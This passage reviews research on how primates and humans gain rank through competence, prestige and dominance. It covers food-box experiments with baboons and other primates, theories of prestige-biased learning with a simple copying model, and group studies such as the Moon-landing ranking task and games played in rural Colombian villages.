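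O'Hearn, Beckmann and colleagues (2025), in *Increased female competition for males with enhanced foraging skills in Guinea baboons*, tried to tell them apart. Guinea baboons live in units of one breeding male with one or more females and their young, and several units make up a party. The researchers trained three males, one in a German zoo and two in wild parties in Senegal, to pull the lever on a food box. They locked the box if any other baboon tried the lever. In the wild, each of the first nine pulls released about 100 grams of peanuts, and the tenth released another 1.3 kilograms in a heap that many animals could share.

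The researchers put the boxes out daily for ten working days in the zoo and for up to 15 days in the wild, then took them away and kept watching. The others' interest in the male should have faded if they had valued him only for the peanuts, but lasted if they had concluded that he was a good forager.

The females in his unit groomed him more while the box was there. In the researchers' statistical model, an extra hour of eating peanuts raised a female's grooming from 1.6% to 17.7% of the time that observers watched him. After a similar amount of eating, wild females also started a fight near him about every two and a half hours instead of every ten. They directed 60% of this aggression at other females in the same unit, so they seem to have been competing for him. Most of the effect came from one or two females in each unit who were already the male's closest companions. Grooming and aggression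 both returned to their earlier levels within two weeks of the box's removal.

When the three male specialists worked their boxes, 43 of the 93 baboons nearby ate but only 13 groomed the specialist, all of them females from his own unit. Yet baboons from outside the unit did 42% of the eating, and most of these were adult males. One of them ate for almost three and a half hours in total, longer than any female in his party. Other males did not approach the specialist more often than before. Male Guinea baboons in a party have strong bonds and can usually feed side by side, so they may have had no reason to groom the specialist for food they could get anyway.

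The females' loss of interest suggests that they valued the outcome, but they may instead have recognised that a male was good with one particular box and stopped caring once the box was gone. O'Hearn and colleagues accept that their experiment cannot separate these two explanations. The loss of interest does count against a halo effect, in which an animal that succeeds at one task seems good at everything.

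Lemurs give more reason to think that knowledge itself can attract others. In *Knowledgeable Lemurs Become More Central in Social Networks* (2018), Kulahci and colleagues gave ring-tailed lemurs a new foraging task. Lemurs that others had often watched solving it received more friendly contact afterwards, although they had not become friendlier themselves. The change persisted after the researchers removed the task. No lemur was the group's only provider, and an onlooker could have benefited from staying close to a solver and learning the solution. This resembles the theory of prestige in humans, in which people defer to those they want to learn from.

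But the researchers did not choose which lemurs would become skilled. Lemurs that had approached others more before the experiment were more likely to learn the task, so the successful ones may have differed from the rest in other ways. Friendly contact also differs from deference, since a lemur could spend more time grooming a skilled companion without giving way to it over food or following its lead.

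Chimpanzees may recognise competence, at least to a limited extent. O'Hearn and colleagues describe an experiment by Keupp and Herrmann in which captive chimpanzees chose partners based on how skilled they had been at the same task. In an earlier experiment, however, chimpanzees seemed to keep a partner after a success and switch after a failure, which they could do without any broader judgement of the partner's ability.

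*Social evaluation of skilfulness in Tonkean macaques (Macaca tonkeana) and brown capuchins* (Hirel, Marziliano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether monkeys would prefer a skilful human. Ten macaques and nine capuchins watched two familiar people handle transparent containers of raisins. One person always opened them and the other always failed. When the monkeys chose who should open the next container, they picked the skilful person in 85 of 144 trials, or 59%. The researchers could not distinguish this from chance, but they note that the monkeys had chosen that person in only 35% of trials before the demonstrations.

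This apparent shift may come mostly from how the researchers assigned the roles. They ran eight trials to see which person each monkey preferred, then gave that person the unskilled role. Even a monkey choosing at random would usually pick one person less often than the other, and that person would get about 36% of its choices on average. The monkeys therefore may not have disliked the skilful person to begin with. They did look longer at the skilful person while both people were working on a container. But during the demonstrations they had received raisins only after the skilful person's turns, so they may have learned to associate that person with food without judging anyone's ability.

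The experiments with food boxes lasted only weeks, and the boxes supplied an unusually large amount of food. Meat offers a more natural test, because male baboons sometimes catch young antelopes and let others eat from the carcass. *Meat Acquisition Skill and Male Reproductive Success in Guinea Baboons* (O'Hearn, Dal Pesco and colleagues, 2026) combined 109 records of meat-eating with nine years of observations in Senegal. The researchers expected males that got meat more often to attract more females and keep them for longer. They found no evidence that these males had more females, based on 235 yearly records of 57 males. They also studied 236 male-female pairs and found no evidence that females stayed longer with males that got more meat or let them have more of it.

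Males had passed meat to the female in only 28 of those pairs, so the study could have missed a modest effect. But the researchers' explanations fit what happened with the food boxes. A skill gives its owner little leverage if others seldom need it or can easily get the same thing elsewhere. The researchers recorded meat-eating only about once a month, and 41% of the transfers females received came from outside their own male's supply. Females caught the prey themselves in seven of the 64 cases where the catcher was known.

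### Is competence the only way to the top?

The primatologist Bernard Chapais argued in 2015 that humans and other primates gain high rank only through competence. He counts coercion as part of this route, because an animal needs competence to dominate others and gains a kind of prestige by doing it well. He divides primate dominance into a competitive part, which is physical coercion, and a cooperative part, in which others are drawn to high-ranking animals for their competence, for example because a strong animal makes a useful ally.

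Chapais regards this attraction as an early form of prestige. He suggests that when humans began to accumulate knowledge over generations, the same attraction extended to people who excelled in all sorts of cultural skills. He also thinks that competence gives humans and other primates the same general type of power, which is power over those who depend on their competence.

The vervet experiments support the point about dependence, since dominant monkeys changed their behaviour towards a weaker one because they needed what she could do. The baboons give some support to the idea that competence attracts others. Females competed for a male who could open the box, but they lost interest once he had no more peanuts to offer. If this was an early form of prestige, it was much more conditional than human prestige, since people still respect a surgeon who has retired.

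The claim that there is only one way to the top is harder to defend. The rhesus provider had a valuable ability that was unique in her group, but her rank did not change. Chapais could reply that four weeks is too short or that opening a box is the wrong kind of competence. None of these experiments made an animal better at fighting or forming alliances, which probably matter more for rank among macaques.

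These replies are reasonable, but the second could make the claim true by definition. If "competence" means whatever helps an animal rise in rank, no experiment could show an animal rising without it. If it means being good at something, young macaques are a clear counterexample, because they inherit their rank from their mothers.

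## How skill earns voluntary deference among humans

The monkeys that groomed a food provider mostly seemed to want food, but people can also learn a companion's skill and use it for the rest of their lives. Henrich and Gil-White built their theory of prestige on this fact. In *The evolution of prestige*, they treat knowledge as a good that people acquire by staying close to somebody who has it, and deference as what they give in return for that access.

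### Paying to learn

Hardly anyone could work out alone how to make a good bow, track an antelope and tell which plants are medicine. Humans learn most such things from each other, and some people are much better to learn from than others. In *The Big Man Mechanism*, Henrich, Chudek and Boyd (2015) describe how prestige could have evolved from this. In their account, once our ancestors could imitate the details of what others did, natural selection favoured learners who compared the people they might copy, whom researchers call "models", and chose the best.

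People worth learning from are scarce, so learners compete for their company. A skilled hunter has little reason to take along a clumsy beginner who may scare off the prey, unless the beginner offers something in return. So learners help with the hunter's projects, give way to him in conversation, praise him in public and bring him gifts. If the theory is right, people inclined to do these things got closer to the most skilled people and learned more, so the inclination spread.

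Their deference also gave everybody else useful information. A newcomer may be unable to tell a good hunter from a lucky one, but can easily see whom the others listen to. *Prestige-biased social learning* (Jiménez and Mesoudi, 2019), a review of the evidence, calls this a second-order cue, because it comes from how other learners treat the person they might learn from. First-order cues, such as age, confidence or a job title, belong to that person. They are often easier to fake, because acting confident is easier than getting a whole village to ask for your advice.

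Even a learner who has found the right person to imitate may not know which habits to copy. Henrich and colleagues imagine a girl watching the best hunter in her community. He leaves early, eats a lot of carrots, says a prayer before he shoots, puts charcoal on his face and adds a third feather to his arrows. She can't tell which of these help, so she copies most or all of them. Henrich and Gil-White expected this broad copying to give prestigious people influence on subjects they know little about, as when an actor recommends a diet.

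The evidence for that last prediction is thin. In experiments by Chudek and colleagues that Jiménez and Mesoudi review, children aged three and four saw bystanders pay attention to one adult and not another. The children tended to share that adult's preferences, but they did not follow the adult's choice of objects when the adult had shown preferences only about food.

Descriptions of small societies fit the broader theory better. Henrich and colleagues quote the anthropologist Alfred Radcliffe-Brown on the Andaman Islanders, among whom a man gained influence by being generous, even-tempered and skilled at hunting or fighting. Younger men attached themselves to him, brought him presents, helped him cut canoes and joined his turtle hunts, though he held no office that obliged them to.

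### How prestige differs from dominance

People submit to a dominant person to avoid harm, so we would expect them to keep their distance, whereas learners need to be near a prestigious person and should seek them out. Kevin Simler's essay *Social Status*, on his blog Melting Asphalt, extends this contrast to where people look. Staring at a dominant person can count as a challenge, so subordinates glance quickly and look away first. Looking at a prestigious person is closer to a gift, and audiences do it openly. How people look at someone therefore reveals more about that person's kind of status than how much they look, because a frightened employee also has good reason to keep track of the boss.

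People should also copy those they admire and find them persuasive, whereas someone who hands over lunch money to a bully has no particular reason to copy how the bully talks.

People who hold high rank through prestige should also behave differently from those who hold it through dominance. A dominant person treats deference as a right, while a prestigious person depends on others choosing to defer and could lose that deference by seeming entitled. Simler points to performers who bow to applause and Oscar winners who thank everyone they can think of.

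Henrich and colleagues add a mathematical argument for why prestigious people might be generous. If followers copy their leader, a generous leader makes them more generous and shares in the benefits. In their model, natural selection then favours generosity in leaders, but only in fairly small groups. When followers defer to the leader without copying, the model produces little generosity or cooperation.

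Some of these predictions have better support than others. In several experiments that Jiménez and Mesoudi review, people paid more attention to high-prestige individuals. People also say they would prefer them as neighbours, business partners and holiday companions. But as of 2019, Jiménez and Mesoudi knew of no study that had directly examined how learners try to get close to prestigious people, and someone might want a prestigious neighbour for reasons unrelated to learning.

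### Whether prestige tracks skill

Deferring to prestigious people is a good way to learn only if they tend to know more than others. Among the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues asked people to rank hunters from photographs and then tested the hunters. Men with a better reputation aimed more accurately, could pull a stronger bow and knew more animal calls, though they did not have sharper eyesight.

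Reyes-García and colleagues found that men's knowledge of medicinal plants did not predict their prestige among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon. But their measure was poor. They asked villagers to list important men, and 72% of the nominations went to holders of formal positions, while only 2.5% were for being knowledgeable. Studies in Fiji did link prestige to knowledge of medicinal plants, but they measured whom other people thought knowledgeable, so they don't show whether the admired women actually knew more.

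Researchers have also found less copying than the theory predicts. Jiménez and Mesoudi report little evidence in ethnographic records that people preferentially copy prestigious individuals, although earlier anthropologists may not have been interested in who copied whom. In a study of famous quotations, people liked a line no better when told it was by Vincent van Gogh than when told it was by an invented "Winston Perkins". People can judge for themselves whether they like a quotation, so they had little reason to rely on the name.

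Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, tested more directly when people rely on prestige. They recruited 269 people, in groups of up to ten, for an online quiz of 100 questions on geography, weights, languages and art. On each question, participants could either answer themselves or copy a group member who had already answered. They measured a participant's prestige by how often others had copied that person during the first 40 questions.

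In one condition, the early copiers had seen each other's scores, so being copied often was a sign of ability. In another, they had seen only random ID numbers, so being copied often was not a sign of ability. For the last 60 questions, participants in both conditions chose between seeing how often people had been copied and seeing the ID numbers. They preferred the copying record only when it was a sign of ability. In a third condition, they could choose between the copying record and the scores, and they did not prefer the copying record. People seemed to use prestige sensibly, as a substitute for better information.

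### How copying snowballs

When people copy whoever others copy, a small early lead can grow. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (Morgan, Watson and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a model, an experiment and simulations of evolution. According to an abstract for a 2024 Cultural Evolution Society conference talk, which appears to describe the same project, the model depends on a single number, how sensitive people are to prestige. Depending on that number, influence can be widely shared, held by a few people or held by one.

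A separate model shows how such a number can work. Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, use a parameter for the strength of prestige bias. At zero, people choose whom to copy at random, and as it rises they increasingly choose those with more prestige. A simple formula that behaves this way gives person k the following chance of being copied:

q_k = v_k^s / (v_1^s + v_2^s + … + v_N^s)

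Here v is a person's prestige, s is sensitivity to prestige and N is the number of people. In one version of their model, Nakata and colleagues give a tenth of the population a prestige of 10 and everyone else a prestige of 1. In a group of ten, the one prestigious person would then receive 10% of the copying under the formula when s is 0, about 53% when s is 1 and about 92% when s is 2.

Those prestige values are fixed. If v is instead the number of times others have already copied someone, each choice affects the next. Suppose people have copied one member of a group twice as often as another. When s is 1, they are twice as likely to copy the first member next, so the ratio between the two tends to stay the same. When s is 1/2, they are only about 1.4 times as likely to copy the first, and the ratio tends to shrink. When s is 2, they are four times as likely to, and the ratio tends to grow.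 In this simple version, influence therefore tends to concentrate on whoever gets ahead when s is above a threshold of 1.

Whether the best person gets ahead depends partly on luck. In a hypothetical group of ten, Ana answers 70% of questions correctly and each of the others answers 60% correctly. If the group breaks ties by drawing lots, Ana comes first only about 18% of the time after five questions each, compared with about 9% for each of the others. After 100 questions each, she would come first about 70% of the time, but a group may choose its leader long before then.

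Suppose three people copy Ben in the first round, two copy Ana, and five other members get one copier each. People can also pick themselves, as in Nakata and colleagues' model, which means keeping their own answer. In later rounds, a person's chance of being copied is proportional to their accuracy multiplied by the square of the number of times others have copied them so far. The table shows the average number of copiers in each round, calculated using the averages from earlier rounds. It also shows what happens if Ana and Ben swap places in the first round.

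| Round | Ben ahead at first: copy Ben | Ben ahead at first: copy Ana | Ana ahead at first: copy Ana | Ana ahead at first: copy Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 2.1 | 8.7 | 0.9 |

One copier's choice in the first round determines who ends up leading the group. Ana's greater accuracy would tend to let her catch up if Ben's lead were smaller than 7 to 6, but it can't overcome a lead of 3 to 2. If s were 1/2, the early lead would fade, and Ana would eventually attract about 36% more copying than Ben, whoever started ahead. Actual groups would vary around these averages, so Ana could still overtake Ben by luck.

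The experiment by Morgan and colleagues suggests that people are sensitive enough to prestige for influence to concentrate quickly. Hoodline's *ASU Tempe Study Exposes Why Phoenix Keeps Falling for Experts* (2026) reports that the researchers recruited 800 people online and divided them into 80 groups of ten. According to the university's own account, ASU News' *From leadership to influencers* (2026), participants looked at coloured dots, guessed which colour was most common, and then had to copy somebody else's answer. They could see how often each group member had been right and how often others had copied that person.

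Participants favoured accurate people, but they also favoured people whom others had copied, sometimes more than those who were accurate. In many groups, one or two people shaped most of the decisions within minutes. ASU News compares this inequality of influence to income inequality in many modern societies. The conference abstract describes the leaders as typically, but not always, skilled.

This seems to conflict with Brand and colleagues' finding that people don't prefer the copying record when they can look up actual scores. But Brand's participants had to pick one kind of information, while Morgan's saw both at once and could let popularity sway them without ignoring accuracy. In an earlier experiment on designing virtual arrowheads, which Jiménez and Mesoudi discuss, people also used popularity and scores about equally when they had both, even though the two were unrelated.

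In the evolutionary simulations by Morgan and colleagues, natural selection favoured a tendency to follow prestigious people. That makes sense if each learner has seen only part of what a prestigious person can do, because the others' choices then reveal what one learner has missed. The advantage should shrink when everyone copies everyone else, since ten followers provide little more evidence than one if the other nine just copied the first. The simulations show that this tendency could have evolved, but people could also learn during their lives that those whom many others follow are often worth copying.

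### Deference to a useful ally

Simler doubts that people admire others mainly to learn from them. He admires Meryl Streep without wanting to act. Magnus Carlsen presumably respects other chess grandmasters, although he is better than they are. People also admire beauty and raw athletic talent, which nobody can learn. And schoolteachers would surely have more prestige if teaching were the main thing that earned it.

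He prefers an explanation, taken from the biologist Amotz Zahavi and the cognitive scientist Jean-Louis Dessalles, that people defer to those who would make valuable allies. Zahavi studied Arabian babblers, small desert birds that live in groups and often die if expelled. Babblers compete to help each other. A high-ranking male may push a rival off a lookout post to stand guard himself, or try to force an insect into the rival's beak. In Zahavi's account, helpful birds gain prestige, and rivals challenge them less often and interfere less with their mating. A bird that guards the territory well is worth keeping in the group, even for a rival that might beat it.

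Babblers are an imperfect example of prestige, because dominant birds use force to win contests over who gets to help. Standing guard on an empty stomach also shows strength, so the other birds may be deferring partly to a dangerous opponent. Simler accepts that this may contribute, but points out that it would not explain why the birds feed their rivals.

*The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity* (Price and Van Vugt, 2014) proposes a similar exchange among humans. Leaders take on the burden of providing something that benefits the whole group, and followers give them prestige in return. That burden can be considerable. *A comment on the service-for-prestige theory of leadership* (von Rueden, 2014) mentions greater risk, revenge from people the leader has punished and a worse loss of reputation if the project fails. But deferring is also a burden for followers, so each has a reason to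 enjoy the benefits and leave the deferring to others. The learning account largely avoids this problem, because a learner who doesn't defer may lose access to the expert.

A recent experiment fits the idea that people reward useful service. In *Intelligence alone may not win you status*, Dolan (2026) reports that university students with higher cognitive test scores tended to find better solutions to a group planning puzzle, and that students with better solutions received more respect from a partner after a brief exchange. Intelligence seemed to earn students respect mainly by helping them find better solutions. However, the partner could have valued the solution, the chance to learn from whoever found it, or both.

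Henrich and colleagues accept that people can gain prestige by offering other benefits, such as access to a large circle of friends. They argue that learning must still be central to the explanation, because even young children use signs of prestige to decide whom to imitate, and people ask skilled athletes for advice on many other subjects. An alliance alone would give nobody a reason to imitate an ally's habits. Chapais's view that primates of all species gain high rank only through competence fits more easily with the alliance explanation, which does not require copying.

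### Deference that a crowd enforces

The economist Robin Hanson offers a more cynical explanation in *Prestige As Mob-Enforced Dominance*, on Overcoming Bias. He thinks people often defer because others would punish them if they didn't. An academic who organises a conference without the speakers everybody expects may lose standing, and a reviewer who praises the wrong papers may not be asked to review again. Elite firms hire graduates with prestigious backgrounds partly because clients expect it. In Hanson's view, prestigious people have power over others indirectly, through the crowd that enforces it, rather than directly as dominant people do.

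This explains why people often praise in public what they privately find mediocre, which the other accounts tend to neglect. It also means that deference can look voluntary and still be partly coerced. For example, a junior researcher might cite a famous professor only to avoid objections from reviewers, even though the professor has threatened nobody.

But people can agree about whom to follow without enforcement. Participants in Morgan and colleagues' experiment had no obvious reason to fear the others if they copied an unpopular member, yet they still converged on one or two leaders. Hanson's account also needs some explanation of how the crowd first chose its favourites. Skill, useful service and luck are all plausible explanations, so crowd enforcement may sustain a prestige hierarchy more often than it starts one.

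### Telling the explanations apart

Most everyday cases fit all these accounts. A young lawyer who flatters a senior partner may want to learn from her, get her support or avoid offending the rest of the firm. An experiment could separate the first two motives by offering people two experts, one who will teach them but won't do any work for them, and one who will do the work but won't explain it. If people mainly want to learn, they should defer more to the teacher, and their deference should decline once they have mastered the skill. If they mainly want a useful ally, they should defer more to the expert who does the work, and keep deferring as long as they expect more help.

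Researchers could test Hanson's account by comparing how much people defer when the whole group can see it with how much they defer when only the recipient can. The recipient should see it in both cases, because people who defer in order to learn from someone or gain an ally would otherwise have no reason to do it. If people defer much less when the rest of the group can't see them, fear of the crowd is probably part of the reason, though some may just want to be seen with someone prestigious.

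Existing studies rarely separate the motives this well. For example, van der Vegt and colleagues found that students who thought they lacked expertise gave more help to the experts in their four-person project groups. These students may have wanted to learn from the experts, but they also needed the experts to do good work on a shared project.

### What followers must want, know and be able to do

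Henrich and Gil-White's theory applies only when followers want the skill. Among the Tsimane, von Rueden and colleagues found that good hunters still earned respect, but that hunting ability no longer predicted influence over community decisions. Formal education and fluent Spanish did predict it, apparently because they had become more useful for dealing with the outside world.

Followers also need to judge skill at least roughly, or rely on others who can. A full net of fish is easy to see, but even an expert may struggle to tell whether a medicinal plant cured a patient. Henrich and Broesch suggested that this was why Fijian villagers considered age when choosing whom to learn from about medicinal plants. If nobody can judge the skill, a confident person may gain as much prestige as a competent one, and popularity doesn't indicate who is skilled, as with the random ID numbers in Brand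 and colleagues' quiz.

Deference is voluntary only if followers can leave, or at least stop deferring, without punishment. Otherwise an observer cannot tell whether they stay because they value the person's skill. The "Big Men" of Melanesia, whom Henrich and colleagues describe, had no formal office and gained their first followers through skills such as gardening, oratory and bravery in war. Outside this immediate following, some people cooperated because of what a Big Man and his followers could provide, while others obeyed because his followers could threaten them. The same man could have prestige among the people closest to him and dominance over others who had never admired him.

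## Which route brings influence in human groups

Psychologists disagree about how people gain influence in a group. Some think that groups listen only to members who seem useful, so bullying fails. Others think that people mostly give way to those who intimidate them. Henrich and Gil-White's theory implies that respect (prestige) and fear (dominance) can both bring influence, even in the same group. To test these views, researchers need to measure dominance and prestige in the same people and see whether each predicts influence when the other is held constant.

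### Strangers planning for the Moon

The best-known test comes from Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, in *Two Ways to the Top* (2013). They put 191 students at the University of British Columbia into 36 same-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the Moon. The group then had 20 minutes to agree on a joint ranking, and members would each earn $5 if it was good.

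Afterwards the students rated each other on a scale from 1 to 7. Eight statements measured dominance, including "I am afraid of him/her", and eight measured prestige, including "I respect and admire him/her". Students also rated how much each groupmate had led the task, held high status and received attention. Two research assistants separately rated the students' influence from videos of the discussions.

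The researchers added a measure that did not depend on anyone's opinion. For each student, they counted how many places apart the student's private ranking and the group's ranking put each item, then added up the gaps for all 15 items. A small total means the group's ranking ended up close to the student's own. The average total was about 38, or roughly two and a half places per item.

| | Correlation with dominance | Correlation with prestige |
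|---|---|---|
| Influence, as groupmates rated it | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence, as observers rated it | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Closeness of the group's answer to the student's own | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Liking, as groupmates rated it | −0.06 | 0.73 |

Dominance and prestige had almost no correlation (0.01), and each independently predicted influence. Students high in both had no clear influence beyond the sum of the two effects. Liking does not explain the results, since both effects remained when the researchers controlled for it.

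The high correlations at the top of the table are weaker evidence than they appear, because the same groupmates rated everything in one sitting. Someone who talks over everybody will probably seem both influential and fond of control, whether or not anyone gave way out of fear. Dominance and prestige together explained 84% of the differences in rated influence, but only 12% of the differences in how close the group came to a student's own answer. The second measure is also imperfect, because a student whose private ranking happened to resemble everyone else's would score well without persuading anybody.

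The average dominance rating was also only 2.34 out of 7, so few students seem to have frightened their groupmates. In hawk-dove terms, the students had little to win and hardly any way to do harm, since the prize was a few dollars and they couldn't hit each other or cut each other's pay. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that forceful people get their way in a short conversation, but much weaker evidence that threats work.

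In a second study, 59 other students wore an eye tracker while they watched six 20-second clips of three people from one of the groups. They looked longer at both dominant and prestigious people. After adjusting for where people sat and how long they spoke, each extra point of perceived dominance came with about 1.6 more seconds of looking over the two minutes, and each extra point of prestige with about 1.9 more. People who spoke for an extra tenth of the time were looked at for about 5.4 more seconds.

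Subordinates are supposed to avoid staring at a dominant person, but a person on video cannot object to being stared at. The clips also showed only 12 people, whom the researchers had selected because they differed a lot in dominance and prestige, so the results may not apply as well to groups whose members are more alike.

### What people say earns status

In *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020) analysed ratings of how 240 behaviours, traits and events would affect a man's or woman's "status and reputation" among peers. The raters were 2,751 people in 14 countries, most of them students. The items included being physically strong, being mean or nasty to others, and doing work for charity.

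Separately, 425 Americans judged what each item suggested about a person. Some judged the person's ability to benefit others, and some the willingness to make sacrifices for others. The rest judged either the ability to harm or punish people, or the willingness to use aggression and intimidation for selfish ends. The researchers could then test which quality best predicted an item's effect on status.

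In a statistical model that included all four qualities, a rise of one standard deviation in either kind of benefit went with a rise in status of between 0.28 and 0.60 standard deviations. For the ability to harm, the corresponding figure was 0.11 for men and 0.06 for women. For the willingness to harm, it was 0.06 for men and −0.01 for women. Of these four harm figures, only the 0.11 was clearly above zero.

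Considered on its own, the power to harm was associated with higher status. Durkee and colleagues think this is because that power often helps the group. For example, a strong, assertive person may be good at stopping cheats or defending the group against outsiders. If this explanation is right, someone who can only hurt people would gain little status.

### Obeying someone without admiring them

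Zeng, Cheng and Henrich (2022), in *Dominance in humans*, reply that the survey mostly measured prestige. The question was about "status and reputation", and follow-up studies by Cheng and colleagues found that such words make people think of prestige. Some translations even used a word for prestige itself. Cheng and Henrich helped develop the two-route theory, so they have a stake in the argument, but the criticism seems fair, because a survey about reputation would miss the power of a boss whom people obey but despise.

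Their other objection is statistical. The Americans tended to see the same items as signs of both a power to help and a power to harm, and this overlap makes it hard to estimate the separate effect of each. In face-to-face groups, dominance and prestige ratings usually have little or no correlation, so their effects are easier to separate. When Cheng and colleagues reanalysed the survey to reduce this problem, dominance did matter, though less than prestige.

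Both sides therefore agree that being useful does more for a person's standing than being threatening. They disagree about whether threats add anything of their own. Zeng and colleagues draw on a wide range of evidence that they do:

- Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, physically formidable men were more likely to get their way in disputes, but they did not receive more respect.
- In records of traditional societies, coercive authority contributed to leadership in 59% of the societies surveyed.
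- Across studies of 33 non-industrial societies, men who were physically formidable had more surviving children. The effect was 0.18, compared with 0.30 for good hunters.
- In an experiment by the psychologist Patricia Hawley, pairs of children aged 8 to 11 had one attractive toy between them. Some got to play with it by helping or giving advice, while others did equally well by grabbing, pushing or insulting.

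The Tsimane result is the most useful because it separates getting one's way from being respected. If strength helped only by making men useful to the group, the strong men should have received more respect too. The figures for surviving children are harder to interpret because strength may also help a man hunt, which would bring prestige, and few of the studies measured both.

Zeng and colleagues also discuss evidence that infants under a year old expect the larger or stronger of two rivals to win. This suggests that people are good at recognising dominance, but it does not show that dominance brings influence.

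### When coercion is likely to work

Coercion seems to work better in some situations than in others. Zeng and colleagues expect it to be more effective where people cannot easily leave, because leaving is one of the main ways they can punish a bully. Formal positions also help, since a manager who controls pay and promotion can threaten people without being strong or frightening. Groups may also mistake a dominant person's confidence for skill, especially when members meet only briefly and know little about each other's abilities.

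*Rebels with a cause?* notes that people favor dominant leaders more when the economy is uncertain or groups are competing. *Dominance meets competence* (2026) argues that groups choose dominant people in these conditions because those people seem competent at what the situation requires, such as settling conflicts, defending resources or dealing with enemies.

The line between dominance and prestige is hard to draw when a man's ability to frighten people is useful to his group. Villagers who follow a fierce man because he frightens raiders are granting him rank for a useful ability, which is prestige. If they also follow him because they fear what he would do to them, he has dominance too. A researcher who asks only whether they fear him, or only whether he is useful, will miss one of the two routes.

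### Groups that last longer than an afternoon

A bully may do well in a group for 20 minutes but badly over a year, once people have learned what he contributes and agreed among themselves that they dislike him. *On the dynamics of social hierarchy* (Redhead, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) followed 263 students in 66 groups of three to five. The groups worked for a 16-week semester on a project worth 30% of their grade, and members rated each other in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 16.

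In week 2, both routes predicted rank. The correlation was 0.32 for prestige, controlling for dominance, and 0.20 for dominance, controlling for prestige. The researchers then estimated how a change in one rating affected later changes in another. These estimates are not correlations, so they are useful mainly for comparison with each other:

| Effect over time | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
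| Prestige on later rank | 0.33 | 0.05 to 0.66 |
| Dominance on later rank | 0.12 | −0.09 to 0.38 |
| Rank on later prestige | 1.10 | 0.66 to 1.58 |
| Rank on later dominance | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.47 |

This study gives reasonable support to the claim that prestige lasts. People often cite it as evidence that dominance fades too, but Redhead and colleagues themselves call their result for dominance inconclusive. The interval for dominance includes both no effect and a fairly large one, and it overlaps a lot with the interval for prestige.

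The effect of rank on prestige was the largest in the study. Students who gained rank went on to gain respect, more than the other way round, as the copying models in the previous section would predict. A correlation between respect and influence in an established group may therefore come mostly from influence producing respect. Researchers cannot tell which produces which from a study that measures everything only once.

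Other teams have produced different results. McClanahan and colleagues followed more than 350 MBA students who worked intensively in teams of five or six for a month. According to Zeng and colleagues, students whose teammates saw them as dominant at the start had more influence at the end, even after the researchers accounted for their initial influence. Dominance may last longer among business students because they object to it less, or a month may be too short for a team to turn against someone.

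*Dominance benefits men and prestige benefits women in social influence* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study by Hemant Kakkar in which 99 men and 89 women who used Twitter rated their own dominance and prestige. Kakkar measured their influence by how often other people shared or replied to their posts. More dominant men had more influence, while more dominant women had less. Prestige helped women more than men. Over time, dominance became less effective for both sexes and prestige became more effective.

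This fits poorly with the Moon experiment, where dominance predicted influence about equally well in men's and women's groups. The experiment did find that women liked dominant women less, whereas men did not mind dominant men. On Twitter, people share a post only if they want to, so being disliked could reduce influence more there than in a meeting where everybody has to reach a decision. It is also hard to intimidate a stranger into sharing a post, so Kakkar's results may reflect an assertive style more than coercion.

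### Friends, enemies and coins in rural Colombia

Students can usually put up with an unpleasant teammate until the course ends, but villagers may have to live beside one for decades. Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025), in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, studied 496 people in four rural Colombian communities. Residents named the neighbours they considered prestigious or dominant, as well as their friends and the people they trusted, distrusted or feared.

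They also played three games with real neighbours as the targets. In one they could give money to people, in another they could take it, and in the third they could pay to reduce what someone else received. Players knew whom they were affecting, but the targets would not find out who had done it.

Prestigious people did well on nearly every measure. Others trusted them, befriended them and gave them more, and were less likely to take from them or pay to punish them. Dominant people had more friends and received more gifts too, but neighbours feared and distrusted them, took from them more and punished them more. Redhead and colleagues suggest that dominant people may get support from some residents because they hold local authority and can be useful allies, but conclude that dominance was a disadvantage overall.

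However, players punished one another in only 619 of about 72,000 possible pairings, or fewer than 1%. Secrecy also removed the main reason to leave a dominant person alone, which is fear of retaliation. The games are therefore good evidence that many people would like to act against dominant neighbours, but weaker evidence of how often anyone dares to do so openly. They also cannot show how often dominant people get their way in village decisions, because they measured how neighbours treat those people.

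### Choosing someone to answer the questions

*Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* tested whom groups choose when they need one person for a particular task. The researchers visited 30 existing groups of five in Cornwall, including sports clubs, bands, businesses and chess clubs. Members took a 40-question quiz alone, then had ten minutes to answer the same questions together. They then voted secretly for someone to answer bonus questions on the group's behalf, with a prize of £500 for the best group.

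Members tended to vote for those who had scored well, even though nobody had seen anyone else's individual score. Someone who had answered about four more questions correctly had roughly twice the odds of becoming the representative. Ten minutes of discussion was evidently enough for people to get a fair idea of who knew the answers. How influential a person had seemed during the discussion mattered even more than their score.

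Neither prestige nor dominance predicted the choice. A model that used only prestige ratings did no better than one that used no information about the members. Prestige was unrelated to quiz scores and tended to go to people the group had already named as someone to learn from or as influential, such as a team captain.

A group can therefore choose someone for a task without granting them rank, at least over a single afternoon. A rowing club, for example, can let its newest member answer the geography questions for everybody because she is the best at geography, without giving her any more say in how to run the club. If the club entered a quiz every week, her knowledge might start to bring her prestige, but nobody has followed these groups over time to find out.

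Women scored as well as men, but the odds that their group would choose them were only about a third as high. The researchers had not predicted this result, so another team should check it, but it suggests that groups can recognize competence and still overlook some competent people.

### Combative people at work

In *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work* (2020), Anderson, Sharps and colleagues measured people's personalities before they began their careers and their power at work about 14 years later. Disagreeable people had not gained more power than others. If intimidation brings power, these aggressive and selfish people should have gained more.

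The researchers also looked at how people behaved at work, which helps explain the result. Disagreeable people behaved more dominantly and aggressively, which went with greater power. But they were also less generous and less concerned with their colleagues, which went with less power, and the two effects cancelled out.

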